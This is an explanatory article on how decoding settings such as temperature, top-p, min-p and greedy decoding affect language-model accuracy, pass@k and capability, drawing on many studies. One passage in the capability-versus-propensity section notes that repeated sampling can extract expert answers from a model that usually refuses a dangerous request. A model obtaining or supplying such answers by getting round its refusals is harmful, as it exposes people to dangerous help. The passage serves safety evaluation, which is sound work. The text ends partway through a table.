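# Do Decoding Constraints Change What a Language Model Can Do?

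## How a language model picks its words, and what "can do" may mean

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A separate procedure, called decoding, turns those probabilities into words. Whoever runs the model can change this procedure without retraining the model, because the change doesn't affect the weights, the learned numbers that determine the probabilities. With some settings, the procedure always picks the most likely continuation. Other settings make it pick at random, forbid certain words or cut the text off at a fixed length. Developers and outside evaluators often test a model under one group of settings while people use it under another, so it matters whether the settings change what the model can do.

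Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, asked Google's PaLM-2 Large whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. Taking the most likely word at every step produced the wrong answer, that Cage was born in an odd year. Wang and Zhou then kept the weights and the question the same, but began the answer with the model's fourth-ranked opening instead of its first and took the most likely continuation from there. The answer became "1964, an even year." Changing the opening also corrected the answer to a sum about the price of sixteen glasses. The default answer gave 60 dollars without any working, while the answer from the tenth-ranked opening included the steps and reached the right figure, 64.

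Wang and Zhou chose these openings by rank. Ordinary random sampling did not have the same effect, because the models they tested were so likely to answer at once that random draws seldom produced an opening that led to worked steps. Going only a little way down the ranking may not be enough. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) reports that when the first-ranked path is wrong, the next few are mostly wrong too, and correct ones become common only further down. Someone also has to pick the good path out of the ten, and Wang and Zhou took the one on which the model was most confident of its final answer, measured as the gap in probability between its top two candidates. On a set of such birth-year questions, accuracy rose from 57% to 95%.

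The effect also appears in competition mathematics. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested one set of weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 500 problems under three samplers. The model solved 49.6% of them when sampling from its unaltered probabilities, and 69.0% when each word choice was sharpened towards the likelier options. It solved 74.8% with a more elaborate sampler, which regenerates parts of a draft and tends to keep the versions with higher overall probability, but this required generating roughly nine times as many words.

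### From scores to text

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model takes the text so far, called the context, as a list of tokens and computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the context. This process repeats until the model produces a stop marker or the text reaches the length limit.

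Softmax usually includes a setting called temperature. If *z* with index *i* is the logit of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$ p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} $$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At a temperature of 1 the formula gives the model's original probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three tokens could open the answer about Cage, and that their logits are 2, 1 and 0:

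| Opening token | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Odd" | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| "Even" | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| "1964" | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the gaps shrink as the temperature rises. "Odd" is about 55 times as likely as "1964" at the lowest temperature and less than three times as likely at the highest.

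As the temperature approaches zero, the probability concentrates on the most likely token. At exactly zero the formula would divide by zero, so software generally switches to greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. *Temperature*, a documentation page from the French AI company Mistral, gives the example of a prompt asking for the best mythical creature in one word. The model always answers "Dragon" at zero, but at 0.2 the first syllable of "Unicorn" also has a chance of being picked.

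Picking the most likely token at each step may not lead to a good answer, or to any answer, so we should not treat the greedy output as the model's real answer and all other outputs as noise. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave a small reasoning model (one trained to write out long working before it answers) a competition problem about pairing twelve letters. Under greedy decoding, the model counted the pairings correctly, then repeated endlessly that each word is a sorted pair of letters. Partly for this reason, developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026).

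Temperature changes how likely each token is but never rules one out. Truncation removes unlikely tokens before the draw and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Li, Sleem and colleagues (2025) define the two most common kinds in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature on Large Language Models*. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed a chosen total. A third kind, min-p, drops tokens whose probability falls below a set fraction of the top token's. When top-p is applied after temperature, the temperature can change which tokens it removes. For example, a top-p of 90% removes "1964" from the table above at temperatures of 0.5 and 1, because "Odd" and "Even" together already exceed 90%. At a temperature of 2, they reach only 81%, so "1964" stays in.

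All the settings that stand between the probabilities and the finished text make up the decoding regime. Its main parts act at different points of the loop:

| Intervention | Where it acts |
|---|---|
| Temperature | On the logits: divides them all by one number |
| Truncation | On the logits: drops unlikely tokens before the draw |
| Constrained decoding | On the logits: gives zero probability to any token that would break a rule or grammar |
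| Watermarking | On the logits or on the random draw, depending on the scheme: leaves a statistical trace that a detector can find |
| Activation steering | On the internal state: adds a chosen vector to the model's intermediate computations |
| Limits on length and reasoning | On the budget: cap the number of tokens |
| Repeated attempts | On the budget: set how many answers the model produces |

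### Four senses of "can do"

In the weakest sense, a model can produce an answer if the answer has any probability above zero. Almost every answer meets this condition, because softmax gives every unmasked token a positive probability, and therefore every finite text within the length limit has one too. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are so improbable that nobody will ever see them. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, illustrate this with an imaginary model named UNIFORM, which ignores its input and draws every token with equal chance. UNIFORM could write any proof or program, but nobody would say it is good at mathematics. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, its chance of producing a particular ten-token answer is about one in 10 to the power of 47. Positive probability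 is still worth keeping as a separate sense of "can do", because truncation and constrained decoding can reduce an answer's probability to zero, while changing the temperature cannot do so as long as it stays above zero.

A more useful sense asks whether a correct answer turns up within a given number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *s*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

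$$ \text{pass@}k = 1-(1-s)^k $$

If a model solves a problem in 2% of tries, it has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. This calculation applies to a single problem, not to an average over a whole test. A 2% average may come from a few problems that the model always solves and many that it never solves, in which case more tries would add nothing.

The measure became standard through Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, on 164 hand-written problems. They generated *n* = 200 programs per problem, counted the number *c* that passed the problem's tests, and averaged this quantity over all problems:

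$$ 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} $$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* programs, drawn from the 200, that contain no correct program. Putting the observed success rate into the earlier formula instead gives an estimate that is too low on average. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one program each and 70.2% with a hundred. Success rates differed much more between individual problems. Of three that Chen and colleagues print, one was solved in 90% of single attempts, one in 17% and one in 0.5%. Even the last has about a 39% chance of being solved at least once in a hundred attempts.

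The number of attempts also limits what a failed test can prove. Wu and colleagues note that successes much rarer than one in *n* will seldom appear in *n* samples. A hundred failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of nearly 3%.

Most users, however, make one attempt and expect it to work. In this sense, a model can do a task if a typical single attempt succeeds, so it cannot do the task with the 2% success rate. The exact cutoff is a matter of choice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds. Success is practically impossible below the first, which is very low, and reliable above the second, while successes between the two are lucky. Harding and Sharadin add that a success should not be a coincidence. In the Nicolas Cage example, the model's second-ranked opening gave the bare answer "Even", which is correct, but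 the model was barely more confident in it than in "Odd". Only the paths that first stated the year look like an ability to answer such questions.

Two models can rank differently in the single-attempt and many-attempts senses of "can do", so the question of which can do more has an answer only for a given number of attempts. Wu and colleagues compared a model before and after further training that rewarded correct answers. On a hard graph-colouring task, the original model succeeded in 12% of single attempts and the trained one in 96%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts per question. On a puzzle about counting legs, the trained model led by 28% to 4% on one attempt, but after 1,024 attempts the original had solved 40% of the questions and the trained one only 30%.

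Finally, "can do" may mean what the deployed system delivers. A released product has a fixed sampler, often has a hidden prompt and content filters, and usually has to return one answer. Pass@k assumes a perfect judge who recognises the correct attempt, which such a product may lack. Chen and colleagues found that, for a version of Codex with extra training, a hundred attempts contained a working program for 77.5% of the problems. When they chose the program with the highest average log-probability per token, without running the tests, the figure fell to 44.5%. A user who can check the answers, for instance by running the code, gets much closer to the higher figure than a user who cannot.

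The invented openings from the temperature table show how much the answer to the title question depends on what "can do" means. Suppose "1964" is the only opening that leads to a properly reasoned answer, and the temperature is lowered from 1 to 0.5. The reasoned answer is still possible, but its chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts falls from nearly 100% to about 80%. On a single attempt, the chance falls from 9% to 1.6%, so the model was already unreliable and is now less reliable. A deployed system that also applies top-p at 90% never produces the reasoned answer at either temperature. Whether the lower temperature took an ability away could therefore be answered with "no", "slightly" or "the ability was never there", and each answer would be defensible.

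Harding and Sharadin would resist part of this. They identify the model with the function that computes the logits, and treat the sampler as a background condition, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases. Bad light does not make the expert less competent. On their account, a model has an ability if there is some set of conditions under which it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at the task. Changing the sampler can then reveal or hide an ability, but does not change whether the model has it. This account fits how evaluators search for the best prompt and settings, and it explains the Cage example. It also settles the question about the weights largely by definition, and Harding and Sharadin concede that the boundary of "the model" is a convention. If the surrounding machinery becomes complex enough, they would count it as part of a new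 model. They also allow for abilities specific to a deployment, with the operator's settings held fixed, and these change with the sampler. For safety, the abilities of the model itself matter if someone may copy the weights and choose other settings, and those of the deployed system matter if nobody can.

### Capability and propensity

None of the four senses covers what a model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do. It lists the European Union's code of practice for AI among the documents that suggest considering propensities. A model may fail a task only because of its tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to jobs very well, except that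 a bias about age or gender distorts its choices.

They also propose a mathematical difference between ability and propensity. In a standard model of test results, more ability always means a higher chance of success. A propensity has an ideal band, and success becomes less likely on either side of it. Their example offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500. The middle option is worth most on average, 15 dollars against 10 and 5. A very cautious system takes the 10 and a reckless one gambles on the 500, though both may be able to do the arithmetic.

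Decoding complicates the distinction between capability and propensity, because an evaluator observes both as frequencies in sampled text. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 98 times out of 100 and complies expertly the other two times. Its propensity to comply is low under the decoding settings used, but its capability is not, and a person who can ask a hundred times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one expert answer. A model that tries every time and succeeds 2% of the time would produce the same number of harmful answers without ever refusing. To tell the two models apart, an evaluator has to record refusals and failed attempts separately, along with the settings that produced them.

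## How a small change to each word choice affects a whole answer

An answer can be thousands of tokens long, and each token becomes part of the context for those after it. An intervention that barely changes any single choice can therefore change the whole answer a lot or hardly at all. This applies to temperature, watermarks, steering and every other intervention.

### Preserving, tilting and removing

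The probability that a model writes a particular answer *y* of *n* tokens to a prompt *x* is a product with one factor per token:

$$ P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) $$

Each factor is the probability of the token at position *t*, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Interventions fall into three classes according to what they do to these factors:

| Class | Effect | Examples |
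|---|---|---|
| Preserving | Leaves the probability of every answer as it was | Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them; distortion-free watermarks, averaged over all secret keys |
| Tilting | Raises some factors and lowers others, but none to zero | Temperature above zero; watermarks that favour certain tokens; activation steering |
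| Removing | Sets some factors to zero | Greedy decoding; truncation; constrained decoding; length limits |

*Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a watermark that preserves the distribution when averaged over all secret keys can still change individual token choices in a given text.

Only removing a token can make an answer impossible, because one zero makes the product of the token probabilities zero. Removal shrinks the support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero. The loss may still be small, because removing a token at one point eliminates only the answers that continue with that token, and the model may reach the same conclusion in other words.

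Adjusting the probabilities of each token also has a different effect from adjusting the probabilities of complete answers in the same way. Suppose a model opens with A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten endings, and opens with B 40% of the time and always ends the same way. The B answer is the most likely complete answer, at 40% against 6% for each A answer. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each token and rescales them, which cuts B's share to 31%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of complete answers instead raises it to 82%. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) show in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* that the gap between the two procedures can be arbitrarily large even for answers of two tokens. Karan and Du's more elaborate sampler is therefore not equivalent to lowering the temperature.

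### Compounding and repair

Suppose each token has a small, independent chance *e* of a slip that ruins the answer. An answer of *n* tokens then has no slips with probability (1 − *e*) to the power of *n*. Raising *e* from 0.0001 to 0.001 reduces the share of 1,000-token answers without a slip from about 90% to about 37%. An intervention that raised *e* this much would spoil less than one extra token in a thousand, so a reader who checked tokens one by one would hardly notice it.

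Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace the argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who used it in 2023 to claim that models writing one token at a time must fail on long outputs. They think it rests on bad assumptions, most obviously that no slip is ever repaired. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this assumption explicit in a formal model, where extending the generated text and the correct text never brings them closer together. But real models do go back and correct themselves. If a model repairs nine out of ten slips, a slip rate of 0.001 does only as much harm as an unrepaired rate of 0.0001, and the share of good answers returns to about 90%.

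*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) follows one solution by a reasoning model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At each of 128 line breaks, the researchers had the model finish the solution 16 times and counted the correct endings. The share of correct endings changed by at least 25 percentage points at eight of the breaks before it settled at 100%. Eight changes that large cannot all be increases, so the model's chance of success seems to have fallen at times and then recovered. But 16 endings give only a rough estimate of that chance, so some of the changes may be noise.

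The compounding argument also assumes that all tokens are equally dangerous. Arbuzov and colleagues replace the single slip rate with two, one for *m* key tokens and a much lower one for the rest:

$$ P(\text{clean}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{m}\,(1-e_{\text{other}})^{n-m} $$

If 50 of an answer's 1,000 tokens are key and the others never go wrong, 95% of answers have no slips when the slip rate on key tokens is 0.001, and 61% have none when it is 0.01. According to the paper, nobody has yet measured the number of key tokens and the slip rates for key and other tokens together on one benchmark. Its formula is a plausible interpretation of other people's results and has not been fitted to data.

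### A cap on the change

The compounding calculation starts from an assumed slip rate. A different calculation starts from something an evaluator can measure, the change in the token probabilities, and limits how far the success rate can move. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one token with original probabilities *p* and altered probabilities *q*, this is

$$ D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} $$

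where *v* runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and moving a 50–50 choice to 50.7–49.3 amounts to about 0.0001 nats.

KL divergences add up along the text. The divergence between two distributions over whole answers equals the sum of the average divergences at each position. Pinsker's inequality then says that the probability of any event can differ by at most the square root of half that sum. "The answer is correct" is such an event, so if *S* is the success rate before the intervention and *S*′ the rate after it,

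$$ |S - S'| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_t} $$

where *D* with index *t* is the average divergence at position *t*. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use both steps to study a training problem, in which the software that generates text and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities.

For 500 tokens at 0.0001 nats each, the total is 0.05 nats, and the success rate can change by at most about 16 percentage points. This limit grows with the square root of the length, reaching 32 points at 2,000 tokens and 71 at 10,000, a length that reasoning models reach on competition problems. At 20,000 tokens the limit is 100 points, so it no longer rules out any change in the success rate.

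The cap can be close to the actual change. In the compounding example, raising the slip rate from 0.0001 to 0.001 amounts to about 0.00067 nats per token, or 0.67 nats over 1,000 tokens. That caps the change at 58 percentage points, and the actual fall, from 90.5% to 36.8%, is 54 points.

The bound holds only if the prompt and the judging stay the same and the averages come from text that the model writes under the original settings, not from a set of reference answers. The altered settings must also be able to produce everything that the original settings could. If truncation or a mask removes a token that had any probability, the divergence becomes infinite and the bound is useless. Measuring the divergence from the truncated distribution to the full one instead avoids this, because that divergence is finite and depends only on how much probability the truncation discards.

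When a constraint removes tokens, a lemma in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) often gives a tighter bound than KL divergence does. It adds up the total variation (the largest change in the probability of any event) at each token. If truncation discards 0.01% of the probability at every token, this sum limits the change over 500 tokens to 5 percentage points, while the KL bound allows 16. For 500 shifts from 50–50 to 50.7–49.3, the sum exceeds 100 points, so only the KL bound is useful. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore use whichever bound is lower.

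The reassurance does not apply to greedy decoding. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model completing a recipe that calls for sugar, flour and something else, with "eggs" at a probability of 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how a server groups its users' requests, may reverse the order. The probabilities before and after the reversal differ by about two millionths of a nat, but one greedy run continues with "eggs" and the other with "butter", and the texts may have little in common after that.

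A limit in percentage points also gives little information about rare behaviour. If a model gives a harmful answer in 0.1% of attempts, a total divergence of 0.05 nats could raise that rate to about 5% or reduce it to almost zero. Over a hundred attempts, the rise would increase the chance of at least one harmful answer from about 10% to more than 99%.

### Forking tokens

An average change of 0.0001 nats per token can come from one large change. If an intervention leaves 499 of 500 tokens unchanged, the whole 0.05 nats can come from a single token, moving it from a 50–50 choice to about 65–35. If that choice decides whether the answer is right, the success rate changes by 15 points, almost as much as the cap allows. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on whether a few tokens determine if real answers are right, and on whether the intervention affects those tokens.

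In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested how changing a single token affects GPT-3.5's final answer, using 30 items from each of seven tasks. They recorded one answer to each item. Then, at every position, they substituted each alternative token that had a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the text 30 times and compared the final answers. This took about a million tokens per item. One question asked the model to identify an actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and the outcome switched almost entirely to Mia Sara. In an arithmetic problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket.

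Such abrupt shifts were common in some tasks and absent in others. A statistical test found at least one shift in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 27% to 43% of answers on mathematics and general knowledge, and in none on a coin-flip puzzle. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a sampled answer was to reach its end without drawing a token that would redirect it. The averages ran from 13% to 33% across tasks, and even the coin-flip puzzle averaged only 20%. An answer can therefore show no abrupt shift and still have passed many points where an unlikely token would have redirected it.

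Repeating this experiment on long reasoning would be very expensive, so later studies mostly look for forks by entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is at a token:

$$ H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v) $$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 nats for an even choice between two. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured entropy for a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672, roughly that of a 60–40 choice. The tokens with the highest entropy were words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Those with the lowest completed words, code or formulas.

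Wang and colleagues then set separate temperatures for the fifth of tokens where the model was least certain and for the rest. Lowering the temperature only at the uncertain tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it at the other tokens could turn the output into nonsense, while raising it at the uncertain ones did far less harm. They also trained models using updates from only the uncertain tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 56.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 45.6% when trained on all tokens, but an 8-billion-parameter model gained less than a point. The temperature test is more relevant to decoding, because the training result concerns what a model learns from a token, not what happens when a sampler changes it.

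Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, resampled finished answers to 20 mathematics problems per model. They picked 32-token stretches with high or low entropy, matched for position, and had the model continue 64 times from just before each. When Qwen3-4B-Base's original answer was correct, 39% of continuations from before a high-entropy stretch were also correct, compared with 58% from before a low-entropy one. When the original answer was wrong, the figures were 16% and 7%. Extra randomness at a high-entropy point can therefore turn a correct answer wrong or a wrong answer correct, and its net effect depends on how often the model was already heading for a correct answer.

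The most direct evidence that few tokens matter comes from *Sparse but Critical* (2026), in which Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team mixed the outputs of two models. One was the base model Qwen2.5-32B and the other a version with further training that rewarded correct answers, by one of two recipes, SimpleRL or DAPO. One model wrote the text, and the other supplied the next token only where their probabilities differed strongly. On AIME 2024, the results were:

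| Text by | Tokens supplied by | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

Changing at most a tenth of the tokens was enough to gain or lose the entire benefit of the training. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable, and many meant the same to a human reader, but they still led to wrong answers. An intervention can therefore determine whether an answer is right even if it changes few of the tokens. The experiment targeted positions where a stronger and a weaker model disagreed, so it doesn't show that changing any 4% of tokens would have the same effect.

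Entropy is only a rough guide to where these tokens are. Under DAPO, the strong disagreements included tokens the base model had been confident about. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* used four models to compare ways of locating the points where the chance of success changes, and entropy did about as well as picking line breaks blindly. In the OLMo solution, six of the ten highest-entropy positions were where success was already certain. The proposed explanation is that entropy measures freedom of wording, which is high wherever several phrases would serve equally well. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) attribute up to 41% of the high-entropy positions to connecting words and formatting. But they also found that the choice of connecting word can influence the content that follows.

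In other tests, entropy was a better guide to where forks occur. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu restarted solutions at points where entropy had just jumped and at points where it had not. The share of distinct final answers among 16 restarts was 0.63 after a jump and 0.47 elsewhere, a real but modest difference. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) examined the top 1% of positions by entropy in diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order. Between 44% and 79% of these positions, depending on the test, led to at least two outcomes with different meanings. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), which selects forks by the model's confidence, mostly found variables, operators and digits rather than words like "wait", and 83% of its forks fell within or right after a key step. Researchers agree much more on the existence of forks than on how to recognise one without resampling.

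Some disturbances mainly affect undecided tokens. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) compares a model with a copy whose weights have three bits of precision. Reducing precision changes the weights rather than the decoding, but it also shifts the token probabilities. The largest shifts affected words such as "wait" that open a new line of reasoning, while digits and mathematical symbols barely moved. In one example, the compressed model reasoned correctly at first and then kept generating new doubts. According to *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), "wait", "check" and "hold" are common among the most undecided tokens, and models use them to begin checking their work. An intervention may therefore change how often a model checks for errors as well as how often it makes them, so a repair rate measured under one decoding method may not hold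 under another.

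## Temperature and cutting off unlikely tokens

Raising the temperature makes a model more likely to choose a less likely continuation when several are plausible, but it also moves probability to thousands of tokens that make no sense in context. Truncation mainly serves to exclude those tokens. How well it works depends on the truncation rule and on whether the software applies that rule before or after the temperature.

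### What each rule removes

Suppose a model has written "She poured herself a cup of" and gives the next token these invented probabilities:

| Next token | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 80% | 7.6% |
| "coffee" | 9% | 2.6% |
| "water" | 5% | 1.9% |
| "cocoa" | 3% | 1.5% |
| "soup" | 2% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 other tokens together | 1% | 85.2% |

A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability and then rescales the results. Each of the 10,000 other tokens starts at one in a million, which becomes one in a thousand. Before rescaling, those tokens add up to 10, compared with 0.89 for "tea", so text drawn from the right-hand column would be gibberish.

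At a temperature of 1, the three common rules keep different tokens:

- Top-k with *k* = 4 keeps the first four, from "tea" to "cocoa".
- Top-p at 90% keeps "tea", "coffee" and "water", because the running total is 80%, 89%, then 94%.
- Min-p at 0.1 keeps only "tea" and "coffee", because its threshold is 8%, a tenth of the top probability.

After rescaling, min-p leaves "tea" at 90% and "coffee" at 10%.

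If the software applies a temperature of 2 first, top-k still keeps the same four tokens, because temperature never changes the ranking. The distribution is now nearly flat, and the five named drinks have only 15% of the probability, so top-p also keeps about 8,800 other tokens to reach 90%. The next word is one of those other tokens 84% of the time. The min-p threshold falls to 0.76%, so min-p keeps only the five drinks.

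| Rule | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2, temperature first | *T* = 2, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, *k* = 4 | 4 tokens | 4 | 4 |
| Top-p, 90% | 3 tokens | about 8,800 | 3 |
| Min-p, 0.1 | 2 tokens | 5 | 2 |

In the last column, the rule uses the model's original probabilities, and the temperature only evens out the probabilities of the tokens that remain. This excludes nonsense tokens at every temperature, but it also excludes "soup".

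*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which introduced min-p, gives a real example in which a model predicts the word "light" in a sentence explaining that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. At a temperature of 3, the probability of "light" falls from 98.3% to 34.4%. Top-p raises it only to 38%, while min-p removes every token except "light" and "sunlight" and raises it to 81%.

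Min-p still loosens as the temperature rises. Temperature raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power of 1/*T*, so with a base threshold *b*, a token survives if its original probability satisfies

$$ \frac{p_i}{p_{\max}} \ge b^{\,T} $$

With *b* = 0.1, the token needs a tenth of the top probability at a temperature of 1, a hundredth at 2 and a thousandth at 3. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues describe top-k, top-p and min-p as extremely sensitive to temperature. A newer rule, top-nσ, avoids this sensitivity by keeping the tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit. Temperature scales the gaps between logits and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the same tokens are kept at every temperature.

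Programs differ in whether they apply temperature before or after truncation. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the Hugging Face library applied it after truncation in their first study with human readers, while vLLM, another common program, applied it before. (Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe both as applying temperature first.) The same settings can therefore produce different distributions on two systems, so a test report that lists only "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" is incomplete because it doesn't give the order.

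### What temperature does to accuracy

Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between temperatures of 0 and 1, the range that most people use. They gave nine models a multiple-choice exam assembled from standard benchmarks, with five ways of prompting and temperatures from 0 to 1.6. However, the final answer on such an exam is one of a few letters, so an odd phrase before it may not affect the score. Temperature may also have a real effect that is too small for the significance test to detect.

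Li and colleagues tested several abilities in 12 open models of different sizes, released in 2023 and 2024. They ran the models at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 1.9 and asked each question three times. Instruction following hardly changed up to a temperature of 1 and then dropped abruptly. The drop came between 1.0 and 1.3 for small models (1 to 4 billion parameters), between 1.3 and 1.6 for medium ones (6 to 13 billion), and between 1.6 and 1.9, more gradually, for large ones (40 to 80 billion). Translation worsened the most as temperature rose and was best close to zero. Summaries from the large models varied by at most 4% across the whole range, compared with 154% for the small ones. On counterfactual reasoning questions, the medium and large models did slightly better at 1.3 than at lower temperatures.

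GPT-3.5, a weak judge by later standards, graded three of the six abilities. All the runs also used a top-p of 90%, so the curves show the effect of temperature after truncation has removed part of the damage. Even so, the choice of temperature mattered a lot for the smallest models. When Li and colleagues picked a temperature to suit each type of prompt, Llama-3.2-1B's average on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 25.2% at the default temperature of 1 to 49.4%. Llama-3-8B gained about one point, and the larger Mixtral did not improve.

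The tables in *Turning Up the Heat* allow a comparison with and without truncation. These are the scores of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems that the model solves in written steps:

| Temperature | No truncation | Top-p, 90% | Min-p, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| 0.5 | 84.8% | 84.1% | 84.3% |
| 1 | 75.2% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 1.5 | 10.4% | 48.4% | 67.3% |
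| 2 | 0% | 0.1% | 32.2% |

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 lowers accuracy by ten points without truncation and by between four and five with it, so Renze and Guven's finding does not hold for this model and task. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) reports a steeper fall for Microsoft's Phi-4, which had to turn nested expressions into text and back. Its accuracy fell from 35.7% at temperature 0 to 30.7% at 0.4 and 13.9% at 1. Accuracy fell by 22 points on expressions five levels deep but stayed between 53% and 63% on those two levels deep. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, since the model has more chances to make a mistake in a deeper expression.

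Newer models may be less sensitive to temperature. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) compared six models on engineering tasks at twelve temperatures from 0 to 1. When the models answered without reasoning first, accuracy fell as temperature rose for four of the models and barely changed for the other two, Google's Gemma 4 models.

### The mean and the spread

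All these figures are averages, and a single run can land some way from the average. If the model solves problem *i* with probability *s* with index *i*, the variance of its score on one run through *N* problems is

$$ \operatorname{Var} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(1-s_i) $$

Much of the evidence about reasoning models comes from tests as small as AIME, which has 30 problems a year. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. The average would be the same, but with no spread, if the model always solved the same 15 problems and never the others. On a test of 1,000 problems, the standard deviation cannot exceed 1.6 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) examines how reproducible results on such small tests are.

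Phi-4's 22-point loss is clearly a change in the mean, because the five runs at each temperature had a standard deviation below 1.5 points. Other comparisons are less clear. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared greedy decoding with three samples at a temperature of 0.6. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 60.0% on mathematics problems, with a spread of 1.4 points between samples. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 95.0% to 97.2% on a logic test, but its spread was 1.6 points, so the gain may be chance. Individual answers varied more than the averages. Llama's three samples gave the same answer on only 75% of the problems.

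Many researchers test models with greedy decoding because it removes the variation between runs, which makes scores easy to repeat. But the score may be far from the average that users would get with sampling. If sampling gives the correct answer to a problem 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60% of the time, greedy decoding may fail every time.

### Why a low temperature can hurt reasoning models

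For ordinary models, low temperatures are usually the safe choice. Reasoning models can behave differently, and *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) provides one of the clearer measurements. Its subject is Qwen3-32B compressed to two bits per weight. Moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 had these effects:

| | Greedy | *T* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.6% | 65.0% |
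| Answers with repetition loops | 28.8% | 18.0% |
| Answers that used up the token limit | 26.2% | 13.2% |
| Average length in tokens | 10,248 | 7,325 |

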